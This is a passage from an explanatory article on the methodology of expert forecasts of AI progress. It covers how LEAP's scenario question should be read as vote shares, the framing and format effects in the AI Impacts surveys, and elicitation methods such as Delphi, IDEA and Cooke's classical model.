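0.23(*x* − 49)² + 0.77(*x* − 13)² = 229.5 + (*x* − 21.3)²

The penalty is smallest when *x* is 21.3 people, or 37% of the panel, which is the mean of her forecast. If they use absolute error, she should answer the median, which is 13 people, or 23% of the panel. Each person she adds above 13 moves her answer one person closer to the truth in 23% of cases and one further away in the other 77%. Her answer of 23% of the panel matches the chance she gives rapid progress only by coincidence. If she gave it a 40% chance, her best answer under absolute error would still be 13 people.

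According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the mean. But titotal doubts that many panelists would work this out during a long survey.

### What a share reveals about a belief

A mean share is in fact a probability, though of a different event. It is the chance that a panelist drawn at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". If *P* is the forecaster's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share she expects if it doesn't, then:

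expected share = *P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*

When everyone on the panel would recognise the truth, *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%, so the expected share equals *P*. Bouchard's example of a confusing question fits this case. It asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all of them will say yes or nearly all will say no, so a forecaster who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% might feel obliged to answer 100%, but her best answer is 51% if answers are scored by squared error.

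AI progress is harder to recognise than an eruption, so experts with very different beliefs can predict the same share of votes. The table shows what a mean share of 23% would imply under four assumptions about the vote.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 86% | 10% | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
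| 86% | 23% | about 0% |

The last row uses titotal's figures of 49 and 13 people out of 57. A panelist with those expectations would predict a 23% share even if she saw almost no chance of rapid progress.

With three scenarios, the distortion may be smaller. Ana, the hypothetical panelist, gives a 30% probability to slow progress, 50% to moderate and 20% to rapid. Suppose she expects "rapid" to get 2% of the votes in a slow world, 15% in a moderate one and 70% in a rapid one. Her expected share is 0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 15% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 22%, close to the 20% probability she gives rapid progress. But if she predicts the vote only for the world she finds most likely, the moderate one, she will answer 15%.

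Nobody knows which of these things each panelist did. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were predicting. One forecaster who had taken part admitted in a comment on Bouchard's post that he had thought the question was about each scenario's chance of winning the vote. He called his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. One person's mistake is weak evidence about hundreds of others, but the researchers who wrote the question had also mixed up the versions.

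Even so, a panelist who thought rapid progress almost certain would predict a 23% vote share for it only if she also expected most of the panel not to notice it. So the answers still support the finding that most of the panel expected slower progress than the heads of the AI companies did. They can't show whether the average expert put the chance of rapid progress at 15%, 23% or 30%.

### Why ask about a vote at all?

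Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied to Bouchard that some readers find intersubjective resolution unintuitive but that it allows LEAP to reward accuracy.

Ezra Karger, also a co-author of the report, offered titotal a second reason. Suppose Bob will stubbornly call the world "rapid" whatever happens. His own verdict is uninformative, but he may still know what his colleagues will say, and researchers can pay him for predicting it correctly. A reader of titotal's post added that asking about other people's answers can also make respondents more candid, because they feel less pressure to give a respectable answer of their own.

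But as titotal points out, one question cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. If Bob predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid", he might think rapid progress has an even chance and trust the panel to recognise it, or he might think the panelists will answer at random.

Murphy also cited work by Witkowski and colleagues in 2017 and Karger and colleagues in 2021, who scored forecasts against other people's forecasts because a crowd's combined estimate tends to beat most of its members. This supports judging forecasts against a group's judgement, but it doesn't settle how to read LEAP's numbers, because the groups in that work forecast the event, whereas LEAP's panelists will vote in 2030 on what has already happened. A prediction of a group's probability is easier to read as a probability than a prediction of how many panelists will choose a given answer.

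The LEAP team changed its wording in stages. Murphy first agreed to restore the "best matching" qualification where the report had dropped it, but defended describing the answers as probabilities. Bouchard raised the vote-share problem on 20 November 2025. By 2 December, after further discussion with titotal, the team had rewritten the passage to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the project.

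Karger said the point did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the error affected only one of 18 questions, but counted at most five questions about AI progress in a broad sense. Readers were also especially likely to quote the scenario result by itself.

As a remedy, titotal suggested asking panelists how likely each scenario is, then asking either for the chance that it will win the vote or for the share of the panel that would recognise it if it came true. Researchers can score only the second answer. Panelists would have to answer more questions, but researchers would no longer have to guess *a* and *b*.

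### The missing option

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one, which included robots that could load a dishwasher, seemed to Bouchard close to artificial general intelligence. As evidence that it assumed too much progress for the slowest option, Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site whose users tend to expect fast AI progress, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose that matched that view.

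Murphy replied that such a person should choose "slow", because panelists were looking for the best match, not a scenario in which every detail came true. He said the question wasn't meant to cover the extremes, which LEAP covered in other questions, such as the one about AI's impact on society by 2040. The team had tested versions that also described current capabilities, but longer surveys tire respondents and make their answers worse. He added that some people held the opposite view to Bouchard's, that the slow scenario had already arrived.

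"Best match" gives every possible future a place, but it makes the result harder to interpret. A vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects AI to improve about as much as the scenario describes or from someone who expects hardly any improvement. In the first version of the report, Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as one in which progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". That description fits the stagnation option, which the panelists weren't given, and the 28% average for "slow" doesn't show how many of them expected stagnation.

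Bouchard also suspected that the slowest scenario described so much progress that it had pulled the answers upwards. Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute that year, thought the results counted against this. He argued that if panelists had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, they would have predicted more than 28% for it. Bouchard replied that if 95% had gone to "slow", one could equally have argued that panelists had seen through the framing. Answers to one version of a question don't show how panelists would have answered another. Tereick conceded that the researchers could have included an option for progress that fell short of all three scenarios.

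### The version in the economics study

Karger and colleagues changed the question in their survey about the American economy, asking for the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option" among a panel of experts at the end of 2030. They told participants to allow for uncertainty about AI's capabilities and about how much experts would disagree about them.

The answers are therefore probabilities that a scenario will win a vote. This suits the study's conditional forecasts, which depend on the same kind of verdict. But estimating the chance of rapid progress itself requires accounting for the panel's possible errors. If the economists expected "rapid" to win 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, their average of 14% would imply a belief of only 5% in rapid progress. If they instead expected it to win only 2% of the time when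 false, the same average would imply a belief of about 14%.

Before answering, participants saw LEAP's preliminary average predictions of the vote, which were about 30% for "slow", 48% for "moderate" and 22% for "rapid". The researchers correctly described these as shares. A participant who expected the final vote to be close to these shares should have given "rapid" much less than a 22% chance of winning, since 22% of the vote loses to 48%.

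In February and March 2026, LEAP's members answered a shortened version of the same survey. In an appendix, Karger and colleagues compare the median weights the two samples gave the rapid scenario.

| Group | Economics study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 19% | 20% |

Karger and colleagues suggest that the make-up of the samples or the timing could explain the differences. Economists were 57% of the experts in their study but 23% of those in LEAP. The share of economists can't be the whole explanation, because LEAP's median was twice as high even among economists. The two groups of economists may have differed in other ways, and the study by Karger and colleagues began four months before LEAP's wave.

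The two groups of economists gave noticeably different weights to the arrival of powerful AI, but they had similar views about its effects. Under the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.3% to 2030 in the economics study and 3.0% in LEAP.

LEAP's experts as a whole gave the rapid scenario a median of 20% in this wave, with a quarter at 10% or below and a quarter at 30% or above, the same figures as in the first wave. If the shortened survey kept the economics study's wording, replacing a share of the vote with a chance of winning it made no visible difference. That would be surprising if panelists were calculating carefully, but not if many of them took both questions to be about how likely rapid progress is. Opinions could also have shifted between the waves and hidden an effect of the wording.

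### A second dispute over a summary

A later complaint concerned LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, in which panelists predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute reported these numbers correctly, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to a blog summary in which the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

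Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates also explained why such a win might mean little. The human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems were answering different questions, so the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions were about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data can matter more than judgement. New AI systems also had a chance to beat the human score every two weeks. If each of 50 independent attempts had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

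Good Judgment's objection to "bullish" is fair, since a forecaster can expect AI to pass a test soon because she thinks the test is too easy. Good Judgment does have a commercial interest in playing down the prospect that machines will replace superforecasters, because it sells their predictions to governments and companies. The blog summary did say that the significance of the achievement was "debated", though it left out the reasons given in the full report.

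## How much do the wording and format of a question change the answer?

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though one would expect them to be similar because an occupation consists of tasks.

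A gap between two groups' answers could arise because the groups held different views to begin with. The AI Impacts survey, ESPAI, largely rules this out by assigning question versions at random. With hundreds of people in each group, chance rarely produces large differences in opinion, so a large gap in the answers probably comes from the questions.

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before in five leading AI conferences and one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 8% of the addresses failed, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of the rest. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI's dangers would have no special reason to take part. The team offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that this reward brought in more replies.

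AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the response rate fell to 10%, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws its names from.

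### Every task or every occupation

The order of the two dates is odd, and so is the gap between them. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job, and so they can do the job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. But it was more than sixty years later in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, and 56 years later in the newest round, for which Portfolio reports 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

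Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. One is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This assumption should make the predicted date earlier, but it would explain most of the gap only if respondents thought a disruption very likely.

The occupations question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. They already had a late date in mind when they reached "all occupations".

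People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just considered, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

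Unlike the irrelevant number on the wheel, the last job to be automated bears directly on when all jobs will be. The series may have reminded respondents of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked, in which case 2116 is the more considered answer. Researchers could test the effect of the series by asking half the respondents about all occupations first.

Most readers have probably heard only the earlier date, the one for tasks. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations.

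### Naming a year or naming a probability

ESPAI also randomises the format. Half of the respondents get fixed-probability questions throughout and name the number of years until a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half get fixed-year questions and give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For the tasks question the last figure is 40 years, a mistake in an early round that AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds remain comparable.)

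Adamczewski lists the unprocessed answers. For machines that can do every task, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-probability group and 10%, 30% and 50% in the fixed-year group. The chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years was therefore 50% in the first format and 30% in the second. For occupations, the fixed-probability group's median for a 50% chance was 70 years, while the fixed-year group's median chance within 50 years was 10%.

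When Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each format, an even chance of machines doing every task was 17 years away in the fixed-probability format and 34 years away in the fixed-year format. The fixed-year format also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers in either format, so the gap suggests that many respondents work out an answer only when they see the question. Asking for the year by which something is 90% likely may also imply that it will happen eventually, whereas a sceptic asked about fixed years can enter low probabilities. Sceptics who have to name a year sometimes choose a very distant one. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier expert survey, 15 of 164 participants gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, and some explained in the comments that they meant "never".

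Some respondents also misunderstood the format. In 2023, the probabilities given by 206 people fell as the horizon grew, although a milestone can't be less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. Others gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, apparently dividing a total among the dates. The researchers removed all the falling answers. They removed answers that added up to 100% only if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, because a coherent forecaster could also say 10%, 30% and 60%.

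### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives only three points, so the published date of 2047 depends on how Grace and colleagues process the answers. They first fit a smooth curve to each person's points to estimate the probability that person would give for every other year. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

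For the individual curves, they use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail into the distant future. Two numbers determine the shape of a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. The researchers choose the curve with the smallest total squared error:

(*p*₁ − *f*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *f*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *f*₃)²

Here each *p* is a probability from the respondent's answers, and each *f* is the height of the curve in the same year.

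Adamczewski objects that this method gives too little weight to errors near 0% and 100%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is about the same as if the curve had turned 50% into 60%, but the fitted curve cuts the chance of the event not happening by then from one in 10 to one in 5,000. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. But the combined forecast hardly changed when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

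The averaging method matters more. Suppose three people put the chance of a milestone by 2050 at 2%, 20% and 95%. The mean is 39% and the median is 20%. If they say 30%, 70% and 100% for 2080, the mean is about 67% and the median is 70%. The median starts below the mean and ends above it because, unlike the mean, it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. Adamczewski found this pattern for all six milestones he plotted.

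Taking the mean of the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because the researchers record "never" as 100 million years. If one person in 200 says "never", the mean is at least 500,000 years. In the raw answers for occupations, the mean number of years until a 10% chance was about 508,000, although the median was 40.

Adamczewski prefers to pool the answers about tasks and occupations, give the two questions equal weight and take medians. The table compares his result with that of the original method. For occupations, he lists 2110 as the date for a 50% chance, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

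| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and he recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 instead of a single year. Even this range leaves out most of the disagreement, because the middle half of the individual curves ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048.

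Pooling the answers gives a convenient summary but doesn't reconcile them. If people understood "every task" and "every occupation" as different events, the pooled estimate of 2073 isn't a date for either one. If they understood them as the same event, 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, which the analyst chose to weight equally.

### A percentage or odds

An experiment in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on the XPT found a much larger format effect. The participants were college graduates from the general public, not the tournament's experts or superforecasters. Those asked for the risk of human extinction from AI as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. Another group first saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of about 750,000.

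One of the examples was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This could have anchored people's answers, or it could have helped people who rarely think about small probabilities to express what they believed. The odds format could also have made a difference by itself, because it's easier to add zeros to "1 in X" than to type 0.00001%. The experiment changed the examples and the format together, so it can't separate their effects. Separating them would take four groups, with and without examples in each format.

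Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI surveys, argues in the FAQ that the result doesn't seriously undermine her respondents' median of 5%. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and rounded to a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, although they had presumably had more chances to compare the risk with other small risks.

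These are good arguments against rounding as an explanation, but weaker ones against the possibility that people have only a vague sense of danger, which they report as 5% in one format and as a far smaller number in another. Mathematical training may make AI researchers less prone to such large swings, as Grace and colleagues suggest, but Grace did not know of anyone repeating the experiment.

### The same median from different curves

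Changing the format doesn't always move the headline date. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They randomised the question format, as ESPAI does. Before fitting curves, they excluded people whose probabilities fell over time, along with dates of 9999 or later.

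To avoid the problem with gamma curves, the researchers tried up to four more flexible types of curve for each person and accepted one only if it came within a year, or a percentage point, of every answer. No curve was close enough for 109 people, about 9% of those whose answers they tried to fit, so they left these people out of this part of the analysis.

The dates by which people thought subjective experience was 50% likely did not differ significantly between the formats, but the rest of the curves differed. The table shows the average probability from the AI researchers' fitted curves.

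| AI with subjective experience by | Fixed-year format | Fixed-probability format |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% |

The two averages cross in the 2040s, so their 50% dates are almost the same, but their probabilities for the next year differ by more than a factor of four. At short horizons, the fixed-year format gave higher probabilities here but lower ones in ESPAI, so no single correction applies to every AI survey.

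Dreksler and colleagues note that people in the fixed-probability group could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. On a separate question, the average researcher gave a 29% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Anyone who gives a 29% chance of "never" cannot consistently name a year by which subjective experience is 90% likely, but the fixed-probability format required one.

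### Details, parts and options

Scenario questions have further problems because a scenario combines several developments and appears in a list beside other scenarios. The first problem is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended, and the geometric mean was 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the scenario less likely, but people found it more believable because the invasion gave a reason for the suspension.

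Suppose a scenario has five features, and each is 80% likely if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A panelist who judges the scenario by how well its parts fit together may give it a much higher probability. LEAP's best-match rule reduces this risk, but panelists could still rate a vividly detailed scenario as more likely than a plainer description of the same level of progress.

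The nearest evidence from an AI survey comes from ESPAI's questions about extinction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. Respondents who saw the broad version estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Those who saw a narrower version estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The narrower version should get lower answers, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause this outcome. But 51% of the people who saw it gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broad version.

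This looks like the conjunction fallacy, but the evidence is weak. With 661 and 1,321 people in the groups, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if wording had no effect. The medians, 10% and 5%, exaggerate the difference because people prefer round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of respondents answer 10% or more. The narrower version also had the higher median in 2022, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though each version then had only about 150 respondents. The third version, which added "within the next 100 years" to the broad question, got lower answers, as it should.

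A related effect, called unpacking, is that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when a question lists the event's parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler demonstrated it in 1994 with causes of death. Students who estimated the share of deaths from natural causes gave an average of 58%. When others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73%. The list reminds people of possibilities they overlook when they see only the general heading.

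A survey that asks about many AI dangers one by one is prone to this effect. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 categories of risk. The experts thought that if nobody took additional measures, 18 of the categories each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers warn against combining these figures, because the categories overlap. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The study doesn't show how much unpacking raised the estimates, as that would require a comparison group that answered one question about all the risks together.

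The list of options can also influence the answers. When people divide 100% among several options, they tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, so the result depends on how the researchers divided up the possibilities. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this partition dependence in 2005. In their experiments, people who knew more about a subject showed less of it, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

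A simple model treats a reported probability as a mixture of the person's belief and an equal share:

reported probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* ÷ number of options

The weight *w* is the strength of the pull toward an even split among the options. With three scenarios, a panelist who believes rapid progress has a 10% chance, and whose *w* is 0.3, reports 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 33.3%, or 17%. Her answer changes with the list of options even if her opinion of AI stays the same. If the researchers add a fourth option for stagnation, which Bouchard thought LEAP lacked, she reports 14.5%. If they split the rapid scenario in two instead, her answers for the two halves add up to 22%.

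ESPAI contains a hint of this effect. Every respondent saw one of the extinction questions and also a question that assumed machines would one day do every task and asked for the chances of five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Splitting the probability equally gives each outcome 20% when there are five options and 50% when there are two, catastrophe or no catastrophe. Partition dependence should therefore produce lower answers on the five-option question. The answers were lower, with 38% of respondents giving at least 10% to "extremely bad", compared with 47% giving at least 10% on the broad extinction question.

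The difference is too large to be chance. It's also surprising because "extremely bad" could include more than extinction or a permanent loss of power, and assuming that such powerful machines will exist should raise the estimate. But the questions differ in several ways, so this only hints that the number of options affects the answer. A proper test would keep the wording the same and change only the number of options.

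The economists in the study of American growth gave the rapid scenario 14% on average. Any pull towards equal shares would have raised that figure. With a *w* of 0.3, an answer of 14% would correspond to a belief of about 6%. Nobody has measured *w* for these economists, and it could be much smaller if they know the subject well.

### What randomising can and can't fix

Some researchers object to the subject of the questions as well as their wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he criticised those that assumed machines would surpass people at every task. His criticism of that assumption applies to the five-option question,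 but not to the three versions of the extinction question, which assume nothing about whether or when such machines will exist.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. A more specific question would be clearer, but describing how extinction would happen might also make it seem more likely and lead to higher answers. The version about losing control did get higher answers.

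Grace's main defence is that the survey used more than one wording. All four questions about extremely bad outcomes had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. According to AI Impacts, the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result did not come from enthusiasts for the subject. But all four questions asked for percentages, so we can't tell from their agreement whether asking for odds would change the answers.

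Unlike a survey with a single version, randomly assigning respondents to different versions shows how much the wording changes their answers, but it doesn't show which version is more accurate. When Grace and colleagues combined the formats that gave 17 and 34 years, they got 24 years. That figure depends partly on the even split of respondents between formats, and it would have been lower if more of them had received the fixed-probability version.

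Comparisons can be more reliable than the numbers. A format that doubles everyone's time estimates doesn't change which of two groups expects something sooner. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to do every task sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. The direction of a change over time can also be reliable. Even the format that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022, so the format alone can't explain the move towards earlier dates.

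This defence works only if the wording affects both groups similarly. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The college graduates' 5% is higher than that, but their 1 in 15 million in the odds format is far lower. Unless the experts' answers would also have fallen sharply in the odds format, the choice of format determines which group appears more worried.

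## How do other methods of expert elicitation compare?

In LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys, experts answer on their own and the researchers combine the answers. Experts don't have to defend their estimates to colleagues, and their past accuracy doesn't affect how much their answers count. Researchers in fields such as nuclear safety and ecology often show experts one another's reasoning, bring them together with a facilitator, or test them on questions with known answers. These methods take time, so those researchers usually consult a few dozen people at most, whereas an AI survey may reach hundreds or thousands.

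### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the early 1950s. In their first experiment, published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After five questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

In a typical Delphi study, a coordinator sends the experts the same questions, and each answers privately and gives reasons. The coordinator then circulates an anonymous summary, which usually gives the median, the range of the middle half of the answers and the main arguments. The experts answer again, and those whose answers are far from the rest may have to explain why. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

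Unlike a single survey, the Delphi method lets experts learn facts that only a colleague knew, and anonymity keeps a famous professor's guess from counting for more than a good argument. But it takes weeks or months, and some experts drop out between rounds.

Agreement at the end of a Delphi study can be misleading. Suppose three experts give an event a 5%, 20% and 80% chance, and each then moves halfway towards the median of 20% simply because it is the median. Their new answers are 12.5%, 20% and 50%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, but nobody has learned anything about the event.

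In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods and attributed the consensus mainly to group pressure. Gene Rowe and George Wright reached a more favourable view in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of people's separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with groups that met and talked freely, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

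Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, because the researchers needed answers they could check. They are decent evidence that anonymous feedback helps people pool what they already know, but weaker evidence about forecasts of a new technology, where the experts may all lack the same information.

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi in 2021 to draw up a research agenda for forecasting AI progress. Their experts gave high priority to finding ways to validate forecasts before the outcomes are known. Delphi suits this task because a shared list of priorities is useful even if nobody can score it for accuracy.

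### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield framework, which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley first released in 2008, is meant to produce a single probability distribution that the group can accept. Before the meeting, the experts read a dossier of relevant evidence. Each then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median and the quartiles. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's numbers and shows all the curves to the group, and the experts discuss why the curves differ.

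The facilitator asks the experts to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, even if their own opinions still differ. The facilitator then fits a curve to the agreed numbers and tells the group what the curve implies, for example that there is a 5% chance of a value above 60. If that seems wrong, the experts adjust the numbers.

The discussion is most valuable when experts understand a question differently. If one expert counts every use of autocomplete as AI-assisted work and another counts only long exchanges with a chatbot, their curves will be far apart, and the facilitator can find out why within minutes. In an ordinary survey, the same misunderstanding would look like disagreement about the future. LEAP dropped a question about school classrooms that it might have been able to keep after such a discussion.

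A workshop needs a trained facilitator and may take a day or more to cover a few quantities, so it could not replace LEAP's monthly questions to hundreds of people. A confident speaker can also sway the group once anonymity ends. There is little evidence that the agreed distributions are accurate, probably because each workshop produces only a handful of them, often for quantities whose true values nobody will learn for years.

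### The IDEA protocol

Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") partly through work on a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The experts first research a question and give a private estimate. They then see one another's anonymized estimates and reasons and discuss them with a facilitator, often online, but don't have to agree. Afterwards, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the researchers combine the second estimates mathematically.

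Under IDEA, each expert estimates an amount by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate and the chance that the true value lies between those extremes. Suppose Ana, the hypothetical panelist, answers 10, 40, 20 and 60%. To compare her range with those of colleagues who gave other confidence levels, the researchers rescale every range to the same level, such as 80%. They multiply the distance from her best estimate to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7 to 47.

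Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in a 2018 study of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, asked the groups to forecast 14 physical and biological outcomes, and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The groups' combined estimates nearly always beat those of individual members. Discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

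This is a direct test on real forecasts, but it was small and the outcomes were close in time. For AI scenarios, IDEA would probably help most by clarifying the wording of questions and sharing facts that only some panelists know. It would take panelists more time than a survey because they have to answer twice, with a discussion in between.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, in which experts can disagree but those who do well on a test get more weight. The experts answer the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, along with ten or more test questions from their own field whose answers the researchers know. For each question, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

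If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below her lowest number, 45% between her lowest and middle numbers, 45% between her middle and highest numbers, and 5% above the highest. On 20 test questions, that means counts of about 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst compares the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p* by calculating:

*D* = Σ *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

*D* is zero when the two sets of shares match. With *N* test questions, 2*ND* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst uses this distribution to find the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected shares by chance.

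Suppose Dora's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. Her *D* is 0.044, 2*ND* is 1.8, and her score is 0.62. Emil's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. His *D* is 0.51, 2*ND* is 20.4, and his score is about 0.00014.

A second score, for information, measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over the plausible range. It prevents experts from doing well simply by giving very wide ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Information scores usually vary much less between experts than calibration scores do. Dora's calibration score is more than 4,000 times Emil's, so Emil would have almost no influence, however narrow his ranges were.

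In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) looked at 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

It is harder to show that Cooke's weights improve the combined forecast. They beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when the same test questions were used to set the weights and judge the result, but this favours Cooke's weights, which are larger for experts who did well on those questions. A fairer check uses about 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the result. In that check, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that multiplies calibration by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur only about one time in a thousand.

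The gain came from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were much more informative than the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated.

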